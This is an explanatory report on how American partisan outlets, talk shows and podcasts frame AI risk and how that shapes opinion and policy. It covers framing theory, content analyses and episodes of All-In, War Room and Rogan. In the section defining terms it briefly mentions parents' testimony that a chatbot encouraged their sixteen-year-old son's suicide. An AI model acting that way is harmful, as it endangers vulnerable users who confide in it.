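# How podcasts and partisan media frame AI risk, and what this does to public opinion and policy

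## How a technology risk can become a party issue

The term "AI risk" covers harms from artificial intelligence that people already suffer, such as lost jobs, breaches of privacy and chatbots that hurt children, as well as harms that may come later, up to the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Researchers disagree about how likely the worst of these are, and some critics think that companies talk about them mainly to make their products look powerful. Few members of the public can check these claims, and they follow the argument through news programmes, talk shows, websites and podcasts. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, many of those outlets side with one of the two main parties.

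American politicians did not at first divide over AI along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe 2017 to 2022 as a period when both parties treated AI as urgent and some state AI bills won solid bipartisan support. They think this period may be ending. We need a few terms from public opinion research to ask whether the media are helping to cause that change.

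### The terms

"AI risk" covers more than one kind of harm. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf's article about Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, cites Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit group that campaigns for caution. Hornberger divides people's worries into acute harms and existential or long-term ones. The parents of Adam Raine described an acute harm when they told Congress in September 2025 that a chatbot had encouraged their sixteen-year-old son to take his own life. Public warnings that advanced AI could kill all or most people concern an existential one. A senator can be moved by the Raines and think the extinction warnings absurd, so a poll or a vote on "AI safety" is hard to interpret without knowing which harm people had in mind.

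A frame is a way of presenting an issue selectively. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), it can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A show that presents AI as a danger to children will tend to blame careless companies and call for laws on chatbots. A show that presents AI as a race with China will tend to blame regulators and call for more data centres.

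Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. Only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. Outlets that cover AI rarely present the same facts in different words, as the experiment did. One reports a lawsuit over a suicide and another reports a new Chinese model, so if their audiences come away with different views, they may be responding to different facts. Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its readers, because they have ideas of their own.

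Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. If a month of heavy coverage led more Americans to name AI among the country's main problems, without changing what they wanted done about it, that would be agenda-setting. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) is the classic test. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on. They then coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's campaign coverage. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' priorities was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw said that this did not prove their hypothesis. They had compared voters as a group with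 the media as a group, over a handful of issues, and such a correlation would also appear if editors were following their readers' priorities.

A party cue is a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes something, which followers may use to form their own view. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and accused Democrats of stoking a panic. A Republican who had never thought about AI regulation could guess from this what loyal Republicans think of it. Cues from the opposing party can also turn people against a position. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) links the growth of climate scepticism among Republicans to signals from Democratic politicians in particular, which suggests that a prominent Democrat who campaigns for AI rules could reduce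 Republican support for them.

The influence of party cues seems to depend on what else people know. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Cognitive Effort and Policy Information* describes two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking harder alone did not. Most voters know little about any particular AI bill, which suggests that party cues could strongly influence their opinions.

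Selective exposure is the tendency to choose media that fit one's existing views. Someone who already distrusts Silicon Valley may subscribe to a podcast that attacks it, and will then hear a lot about the dangers of AI. This makes the podcast's effect hard to measure, because its listeners would have differed from other people even if the show had never mentioned AI. Selective exposure can also compound the effect of party cues. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes voters who act on signals from both their party and their preferred outlets, often with little regard for accuracy.

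An issue is politicised when it becomes a dispute between parties. This would happen to chatbot laws if legislators who used to pass them together began to vote along party lines. Polarisation is a widening difference between the views of the parties' supporters. Suppose 70 per cent of each party's supporters favour AI regulation, and a year later 80 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans do. Opinion has polarised, and the partisan gap (the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one) has grown from zero to 25 points.

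Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can politicise an issue: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls under. One Idaho bill dealt with software that judges whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Its supporters presented it as a general matter of AI transparency and kept it out of the dispute over criminal justice reform, and it passed with support from both parties. Bills on insurance and hiring divided legislators once the debate turned to equity. Even the early agreement may have been weaker than it looked. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some Republicans accepted light rules because passing them implicitly endorsed the technology, while some Democrats accepted the same rules as a first step towards stricter ones. The evidence is limited, since the four case studies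 cover only bills that became law, and 129 legislative offices answered a survey sent to 7,355 legislators.

### From a warning to a law, and back

Media could turn AI risk into a party issue in five steps. First, someone such as a scientist, a company executive or a bereaved parent gives a warning. Second, outlets decide whether to cover it and how to frame it. Third, the coverage reaches some people. Fourth, it may change their attitudes. Fifth, politicians respond to what they believe voters want.

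Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Content analysis can show what outlets publish, audience data can show whom it reaches, and experiments can show whether a message changes minds under controlled conditions. Effects also shrink from one step to the next. If a series of programmes reached 15 per cent of adults and changed the minds of 10 per cent of them, national opinion would shift by 1.5 percentage points, which most polls could not detect.

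Opinions also spread in the other direction, with politicians taking a position, friendly outlets repeating it, and supporters adopting it. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz (2012) compared voters' opinions before and after campaigns, wars and other upheavals in several countries. He found that people rarely switch to the politician who agrees with them on a policy. More often, they choose a politician first and then adopt the policy. Joe Allen, who covers AI for *War Room*, the podcast of the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, similarly told Woolf that people "look to politicians for social proof".

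Democrats have their own reasons to lead public opinion on AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey on AI and the cost of living by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, arguing that its last slide shows it was meant to find rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies, so it has an interest too. Still, a party that tests which warnings win votes is not only responding to public worry.

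The two directions are hard to separate, partly because the same people are involved at several steps. David Sacks advises Trump on AI and also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. According to Basu, in the week before Trump called the latest AI warnings a hoax, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that they were a coordinated "psyop". The hosts spoke first, but Sacks already worked for Trump. Hosts can also press politicians directly, without first changing listeners' minds. During the 2025 fight over state AI laws, Woolf recounts, Bannon and others took their anger straight to a senator's office.

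### Who disagrees, and who cares

Headlines about AI "dividing the parties" can mean that the parties' supporters disagree about it or that their leaders do, and they often imply that voters care about the issue. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Party supporters may already differ in ways that no leader has exploited. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides in North America. Leaders can also disagree as fiercely within a party as between parties. Among Republicans in 2025, Bannon and Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz, and sided with left-wing Democrats on state AI laws.

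People can hold a firm opinion on an issue without giving it much salience, meaning weight when they vote or act. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken at the November midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. Some voters who chose the economy may have been thinking partly of AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills.

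Turning AI into a party issue may not make people care more about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that investigated why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. The paper's subtitle states its conclusion that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential".

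### The outlets

In Chapel Hill in 1968, nine outlets supplied nearly all the political news, and voters seem to have taken in all of it. McCombs and Shaw found that voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred party in 18 of 24 comparisons. American media in 2026 are far more scattered, and five types of outlet matter here.

Broadcast news means the bulletins of networks such as NBC, CBS and PBS, which aim at a general audience and give most stories a few minutes. Cable opinion shows, such as the evening programmes on Fox News, feature a host who argues a case. Partisan sites publish articles for readers on one side, as the *Federalist*, for which Allen has written, does on the right. Political podcasts like *War Room* do much the same in sound and video, at greater length. Entertainment podcasts, of which *The Joe Rogan Experience* is the best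 known, deal mostly in comedy, sport or celebrity and occasionally interview an AI researcher or executive. Their listeners may not have intended to hear about politics. From here on, a partisan outlet means one whose content consistently favours one party or political side, so a podcast or cable channel may or may not qualify.

Trust in these outlets splits by party. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that only 10 of the outlets it asked about, or 21 per cent, were more trusted than distrusted among both Democrats and Republicans, and many of those 10 cover business and finance. Viewing divides less sharply by party. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used records of what people watched and found that about 15 per cent of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Over half of that audience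 are weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party. Most of these viewers stick to a single partisan channel. A Fox News segment on AI therefore reaches many people who are not firm Republicans and who seldom see a rival partisan channel's version.

Radio Ink's *Pew: One-Third of Americans Now Get News From Podcasts* reports Pew Research Center figures on trust in podcast news. Among people who get news from podcasts, 31 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trust it more than other news, compared with 15 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

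A long podcast interview also gives the guest most of the control over how an issue is framed, whereas in an edited news report the reporter and editor choose the frame. A television reporter may talk to an AI researcher for forty minutes and use two sentences, followed by a sentence from someone who disagrees. A podcast guest with two or three hours has time to define the problem, say who caused it, deal with the obvious objection and propose a remedy. The host may push back or may simply be curious, but there is usually no opposing expert in the room, and checking before release varies a lot from show to show. The guest has time for the qualifications that a news report cuts, but just as much time to make a bad argument. Many people, though, only see the interview as a one-minute clip, which is as short as a news report but leaves out the opposing view.

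### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.
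- **September 2024:** Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoes a state bill on catastrophic risks from AI.
- **January 2025:** Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order.
- **February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that he has come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, a remark that Jacobson and colleagues cite as a sign of the change in policy.
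- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill.
- **August 2025:** Technology companies and investors pledge $200 million to two super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit, to oppose AI-sceptic politicians, Woolf reports.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework, after Republican leaders twice fail to get preemption (a federal bar on states' own AI laws) through Congress, as Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recount.
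- **Early 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using the products of the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Washington Times (2026).
- **September 2026:** Extinction warnings from inside the AI industry spread widely, and Trump calls them a hoax.
- **3 November 2026:** Americans vote in the midterm elections.

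## Content analyses of AI risk in left-leaning and right-leaning news

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, left-leaning newspapers wrote about AI more negatively than right-leaning ones. Studies that count specific harms show a less consistent pattern. Activist websites on the American right complained about AI a good deal, often because they thought it favoured the left, and right-wing outlets mentioned human extinction slightly more often than left-wing ones. These findings come from content analysis, the systematic counting of what a set of texts contains, and they depend heavily on which outlets researchers count as left and right.

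### How a content analysis works

To collect articles, researchers usually search a news database for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and remove duplicates, press releases and irrelevant results. The losses can be large. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, started with 921,057 web addresses from six countries. They kept the 178,172 from established news sites but could download only 31,252, because the rest were dead links or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

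Next, researchers sort the outlets by politics. Most use ratings from AllSides, a company that rates the perceived bias of online written news, or from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Both rate outlets rather than individual articles, so every article in *Slate* counts as left-wing, whatever its author argues.

Researchers can then code the articles in three ways. Human coders can read each article and answer a fixed list of questions about it, and researchers check that two coders give the same answers. This is slow, so the samples tend to be small. A language model can code thousands of articles, and researchers test it against human coders on a few hundred. The easiest method is to have a program count the words on a list, regardless of what the sentences mean.

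The main studies of partisan tone use a word-list tool called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). According to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI*, the tone score is the percentage of positive emotion words in a text minus the percentage of negative ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a small list has "brilliant", "trust", "safe" and "friendly" as positive words, and "fear" and "pain" as negative ones. Here are three sentences of ten words each, with the difference before conversion:

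| Sentence | Positive | Negative | Difference | A reader's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new chatbot is brilliant but some parents fear it. | 10% | 10% | 0 | Mixed |
| Few experts trust the company's promise of safe, friendly AI. | 30% | 0% | +30 | Critical |
| The software spares patients the pain and fear of surgery. | 0% | 20% | −20 | Favourable |

The second and third scores are the wrong way round because the program counts "trust" and "pain" but ignores "few" and "spares". Over thousands of articles, such mistakes partly cancel out, unless they are more common in one side's favourite subjects. An article about racism in policing software will contain many unpleasant words even if the software has improved, while a business story about "strong gains" will score well even if the gains came from sacking people.

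### Tone before ChatGPT

Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023), in *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used LIWC to score 7,840 articles. According to Dolan (2023), in *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, they searched the Factiva news database for English-language articles published between 25 May 2019 and 25 May 2021 that mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", and kept those from outlets with a known AllSides rating. The liberal outlets included *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, and the conservative ones included *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*. The sample therefore included British outlets as well as American ones.

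The liberal outlets had a more negative tone, even after Yi and colleagues controlled for other features of the writing, such as how analytical it was. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third factor accounts for the link between two others. Liberal outlets showed more concern that AI would magnify social biases such as racism, and this concern accounted for their more negative tone, while worries about privacy and unemployment did not.

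The mediation result is plausible, but it rests on correlations, so it can't prove what caused the tone. It may also partly reflect how the variables were measured. If the words used to detect concern about bias also count as negative, any article about bias will score as negative, whatever its author thinks of AI.

The sample covers the year before and the year after the murder of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Coverage of AI became more negative in the second year, and Yi and colleagues think this was because Floyd's death made the media more alert to social bias. Other events could also have contributed. The pandemic lasted throughout that year, and in August 2020 Britain had a national row over an algorithm that marked down school-leavers' exam results, which a search for "algorithm" would pick up.

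Yi and colleagues describe the liberal outlets as more averse to AI, but a tone score can't establish that, because a reporter who exposes an unfair hiring program may simply want a better program. The score also doesn't distinguish that story from one about human extinction, although the two frame AI quite differently. The finding is also dated, because in 2019 stories about AI were often about facial recognition or social media feeds, and the parties had not yet taken their present positions.

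Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, applied the same tool and source of ratings to 14,752 American articles. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. It fell at much the same rate in left, centre and right outlets, so there was no sign that the gap between left and right was widening, though Paluch did not measure the size of that gap.

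Paluch compared articles from the 30 days before ChatGPT's release with those from the 30 days after, and found that the trend in tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones. The earlier study would suggest the opposite, but two months of articles are not enough to establish a reversal.

Paluch also left out opinion pieces, where partisan outlets make many of their arguments. The search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that referred only to ChatGPT.

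### Which harms each side writes about

Counting the harms that an outlet covers captures framing better than measuring tone does, because it shows which problems the outlet chose to write about. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise every harm in each article and assign it to one of seven categories. The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On 300 harms the researchers classified by hand, the model scored 0.90 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The final sample contained 12,385 articles from January 2022 to October 2024, nearly 8,000 of them American.

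The table covers four of these kinds of harm and gives the share of articles in American left-wing and right-wing outlets that mentioned each one. One article can mention several.

| Kind of harm | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

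Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but about different victims. They complained that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial recognition match.

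Right-wing and left-wing outlets also differed on malicious uses of AI. Right-wing outlets accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda" and threaten free speech. Left-wing outlets feared that AI would "elevate extremist content" and help conspiracy theorists spread baseless claims of voter fraud. Politicians from both parties could therefore promise a law against biased AI but have opposite biases in mind.

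The right-wing figures rest on only about 460 articles, three-quarters of them from *Hot Air*, *NewsBusters* and the *Daily Caller*. *NewsBusters* exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so its writers could be expected to find such bias in chatbots. Media Bias/Fact Check puts *Forbes* and *Fortune* in a separate "right-center" group, which had the highest share of articles on socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 40.2 per cent. Merging the two right-leaning groups and the two left-leaning groups shrinks the 11-point gap in the table's first row to 0.3 points, with 37.2 per cent on the right and 37.5 per cent on the left.

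In a second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team coded 16,312 articles about AI harms from 27 countries. Existential risk, which here includes losing control of AI, came up in 9.1 per cent of articles in right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent in left-wing ones. Environmental harm came up in 0.7 per cent of right-wing articles and 2.4 per cent of left-wing ones. The American examples in the six-country study show a similar pattern. When covering the safety of AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak guardrails, and right-wing outlets about AI causing human extinction.

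So extinction was not a left-wing subject in the press before Trump returned to office. But the gap is small, and the two studies are not independent because they use the same news index, period and search terms. The 27-country study's coding was also rougher, with an overall accuracy score of 0.60. Human coders disagreed with a quarter of the model's "existential" labels in the test sample. The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying error, although the model still found 95 per cent of the cases that the human coders had marked. A column that ridiculed the idea of extinction could also count as a mention of it.

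The two studies seem to contradict each other on one point. Right-wing American outlets wrote least about socioeconomic harms in the six-country study, yet in the 27-country study right-wing outlets in North America wrote most about "societal" harms, which appeared in 58.8 per cent of their articles. This is probably because "societal" harms include deception and election manipulation, which the six-country study mostly classifies as malicious use. Which side appears more worried about AI's effects on society could therefore depend on how researchers classify deepfakes.

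### Outside the United States

About half of the articles in the 27-country study dealt with societal harms, such as lost jobs and fraud, and a third dealt with legal harms, such as breaches of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent. That share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 per cent, and lowest in Africa. In North America it was 6.7 per cent. It was 23.1 per cent in right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but Allaham and colleagues had very few articles from these outlets, and three articles out of 13 would give that percentage.

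Differences between countries can reflect the coverage of a single newspaper. In the six-country study, 44.7 per cent of South African articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harms, compared with 25.2 per cent of Israeli ones, but the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72 per cent of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71 per cent of the Israeli ones. The share of articles on malicious use ranged from 31.1 per cent in the United States to 38.7 per cent in Australia. The American figure is more reliable because it draws on 69 news sites.

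A South Korean study is more directly comparable to the American argument about left and right. Dolan (2025), in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*, describes the study, by Mikyung Chang of Korea University. Chang took 584 articles from the seven months after ChatGPT's release. Two trained coders read each one in full, looking for a "development" frame, which stresses growth and progress, or a "crisis" frame, which stresses ethical problems and risks. The conservative *Chosun Ilbo* mostly used the development frame, while the progressive *Hankyoreh* was more likely to use the crisis frame. This resembles the American pattern of 2019 to 2021. But the study had only one newspaper on each side, so the difference could reflect the papers' editors as much as their ideologies.

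British studies disagree on whether left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover AI differently. According to Allaham and colleagues, a 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Five years later, another team found no strong polarisation in headlines about ChatGPT and AI. The European Commission's research service (JRC, 2025) compared mainstream and unreliable sources rather than left and right, using 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI and 4,813 from sources that fact-checkers regard as frequent spreaders of false information.

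### Hype and responsibility in the elite press

Critics who think that companies exaggerate AI's power often blame journalists for helping the companies do so. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, tested this claim on 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded each article for mentions of benefits and drawbacks, and for grand promises or talk of disappointment. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

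Most of the articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, but disappointment was more common than grand promises. Over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only five of the 208 raised the fear of mass unemployment, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 per cent of articles, and the reverse was true in 37 per cent.

The newspapers differed as the earlier tone study would predict. Benefits dominated in 58 per cent of articles in the *Journal*, 38 per cent in the *Times* and 29 per cent in the *Post*. But the *Journal* is a business newspaper as well as a right-leaning one, and a comparison of three papers can't show which trait explains the difference. The *Journal* didn't hype AI more than the other two did, and some of its articles attacked the hype.

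Whether an article emphasised benefits or costs varied more with its sources than with its newspaper. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. The quotations may not be the cause, since reporters may quote the makers because they are already writing a favourable story about a new product. Journalists can also quote only interested parties without adopting their view. In the *Times*, 38 per cent of such articles stressed the costs, compared with 7 per cent in the *Journal*.

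Other researchers have found coverage more or less favourable depending on what they counted. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper from 2020 to 2023 that found more criticism than the usual complaint about hype suggests. These findings are compatible, because a newspaper can be mildly favourable to AI, mainly for economic reasons, without claiming that it will be revolutionary.

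Coverage grew sharply in 2023, and its subjects changed. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of established American media, lists existential risk among the main fears in that year's coverage, alongside disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental harm.

*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whom the *Times* and the *Journal* held responsible for creating and solving the ethical problems of generative AI. The two newspapers held society responsible more often than individuals. A reader who agrees has more reason to want new rules than to tell users to be careful, but that framing doesn't settle whether the government or the industry should write them.

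### Outlets and formats that the samples miss

Almost every one of these studies defines "the right" differently. Yi and colleagues included *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Mail*, while the right-leaning sample in the six-country study was mostly three activist websites. A business reader who likes AI and an activist who thinks chatbots are "woke" may both vote Republican, much as Sacks and Bannon both support Trump, but an average of their views describes neither. The 27-country study also excluded every outlet that Media Bias/Fact Check classes as questionable or conspiracist, which may have removed some of the most partisan sites.

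The studies that sort American AI coverage by political leaning all end by December 2024, so they don't cover Trump's second term, the fight over state AI laws or the extinction warnings of September 2026.

They also leave out most of what Americans watch and hear. The six-country sample includes articles from the websites of CNN, NBC and NPR, but not the networks' broadcasts. None of these counts includes interviews on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, and they give a short post on *Hot Air* the same weight as a front-page investigation in the *Times*.

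## What podcasts and talk shows say about AI risk

Podcast hosts and their guests present AI risk in at least six ways, which do not divide neatly between the parties. Speakers on the American right have described AI as a billionaires' project, a blasphemy, a race the country must win against China, and a threat to human survival. Others on the right say that companies and donors promote fear of extinction to serve their own interests. Speakers on the left attack AI companies' power but disagree about whether the technology is as powerful as the companies say.

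The evidence consists mostly of individual episodes, because researchers have hardly begun to measure what people say about AI on podcasts. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), the study of AI discourse at scale "remains relatively small", and the examples it gives deal with news coverage and academic journals. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) covers 1.1 million transcripts, but they date from May and June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. A later study of arguments about AI risk covers a single show. A dated episode is proof that someone made an argument on air, but not evidence of how common the argument is, and the episodes that attract press coverage are probably not typical.

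### Six frames

The table sorts the six frames by the elements in Entman's definition.

| Frame | The danger | Who is to blame | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist | A few rich men escape the law | Technology billionaires and their friends in Washington | Let states regulate |
| Religious or humanist | Machines take the place of God or of people | Those who want to build a higher intelligence | Restraint, or giving up the attempt |
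| Race with China | China dominates the economy and the battlefield | Regulators who slow American firms | Fewer rules, more data centres |
| Manufactured panic | Frightened voters hand AI to the government | AI companies and wealthy donors | Reject the proposed rules |
| Corporate power | Companies decide how AI changes work and private life | The companies, and a government that lets them | National guardrails |
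| Extinction | People lose control of AI and die | Competition between companies and between countries | International limits |

Speakers often combine these arguments. Those who warn about China usually also claim that the panic over AI is manufactured. The populist complaint is close to the left's complaint about corporate power, but populists tend to add grievances that the left does not share. Woolf notes that they also quarrel with Silicon Valley over visas for foreign engineers.

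### The right against itself

Steve Bannon objects that AI companies want to be above the law. Woolf reports that on the night a compromise over the ban on state AI laws collapsed, Bannon told *The Wall Street Journal* that "these tech bros" could not be left unregulated for a decade. This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent AI will become, and he could make it about banks or drug companies.

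Joe Allen of *War Room* objects to AI on religious grounds. He told Woolf that building AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors", because its makers first copy the human mind and then try to create something greater, "a de facto God". He thinks this should disturb atheists too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, finds a similar belief among evangelicals, who hold that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. A law that made chatbots safe for children would not resolve Allen's objection, which applies to any machine that outranks humans, even a well-behaved one.

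Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News host, questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about AI and religion on 10 September 2025. He began by asking whether ChatGPT is alive, and Altman said no, because it does nothing until someone asks it to (The Singju Post, 2025). Carlson then asked who had chosen ChatGPT's moral rules. *The Digital Crucifixion of Christianity*, in The American Spectator, complained that Altman answered by talking about philosophers and ethicists and never mentioned religion. Carlson reasoned that AI works as a religion if people look to it as a higher power for guidance. On that view, the engineers who write its rules, whom nobody ordained or elected, have taken over some of the work of a church.

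Religious language can also portray AI favourably. The Irish Times column *You don't think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* quotes a clip in which Joe Rogan suggests that Jesus might come back as an AI, since he was born of a virgin and "what is more virgin than a computer?"

The investors who host *All-In* see the political response to AI as the main danger. In an episode from around 30 May 2025, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, they discussed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could soon push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. Chamath Palihapitiya said that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. Trump's adviser David Sacks described a network of money and personal ties. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had funded Open Philanthropy, which supported many groups that warn about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who set up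 Open Philanthropy, is married to Amodei's sister, a co-founder of Anthropic. Two of Biden's AI officials had also gone to work for Anthropic.

Sacks linked these people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. He said they wanted worldwide government control of computing power and were frightening the public to get it. By November 2025 he was arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traces much of their money to a few donors.

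If every link in this network is as Sacks described it, the groups are less independent than they look, and a listener who hears the same warning from five of them should not count it five times. The warning could still be right, and Sacks did not say it was wrong. He told his co-hosts that there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control, and that he thought about it all the time. The claim about fundraising is weaker, because a company that raises money often will issue many of its warnings close to a funding round anyway. Palihapitiya suggested checking the claim by asking a language model.

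Sacks defended the race with China by comparing risks. He guessed that China had about a 30 per cent chance of winning, and thought the chance of losing control of a superintelligence was much lower. By his reasoning, rules that guarded only against the smaller risk would increase the larger one. This comparison ignores how bad each outcome would be. Even a 3 per cent chance of extinction might matter more than a 30 per cent chance of Chinese dominance, because extinction is irreversible. Sacks also argued that Biden's rules would not have prevented the worst outcomes, which is a better objection to them than who supported them.

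The four hosts disagreed about how powerful AI is. Palihapitiya called it, for now, "an exceptionally good autocomplete", which makes it harder to see why a Chinese lead would be a disaster. David Friedberg argued that if AI lets one engineer write twenty times as much software, companies will get a better return on engineers and hire more of them. Jason Calacanis replied that taxi and lorry drivers would have no extra driving to do, and complained that two of his co-hosts had dodged his question about those jobs.

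The theme of manufactured panic continued into 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* in August that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which here means using fear of AI to get rules that protect one's own company. Amodei, who rarely posts on X, replied there after listeners to the episode had already heard the second-hand story.

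Rogan has aired both sides of this dispute. On 26 November 2024, in episode 2234, he interviewed Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had backed Trump. In the excerpt in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, Andreessen describes meetings at which officials planned "full government control" of a few large AI companies and told him not to bother with start-ups. No official was on the show to challenge his account, and Rogan seemed persuaded. In June 2025, however, Rogan spent about twelve minutes of episode 2331 on AI safety and was appalled by the proposed ban on state AI laws. He didn't connect the ban with investors like Andreessen, who had wanted lighter regulation.

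Someone who distrusts any small group with control of AI could hold both positions, objecting to officials who pick a few winning companies and to a law that exempts those companies from state regulation. But Rogan's guests probably influenced him too. Andreessen returned to the show in May 2026 and argued that AI's long-term effects would be "overwhelmingly positive", according to his firm's summary in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026).

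The comedian Theo Von raised the same ban with Vice President JD Vance on 7 June 2025. He read out a newspaper's description of it and called it "really sketchy", as quoted in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). Vance described the disagreement on his own side, between stopping California from imposing progressive rules on AI and letting Tennessee protect country musicians from having their work stolen. On the first point, he reminded Von of the chatbot pictures of a black George Washington. Vance said that he could "go both ways" and correctly predicted that the ban would not survive.

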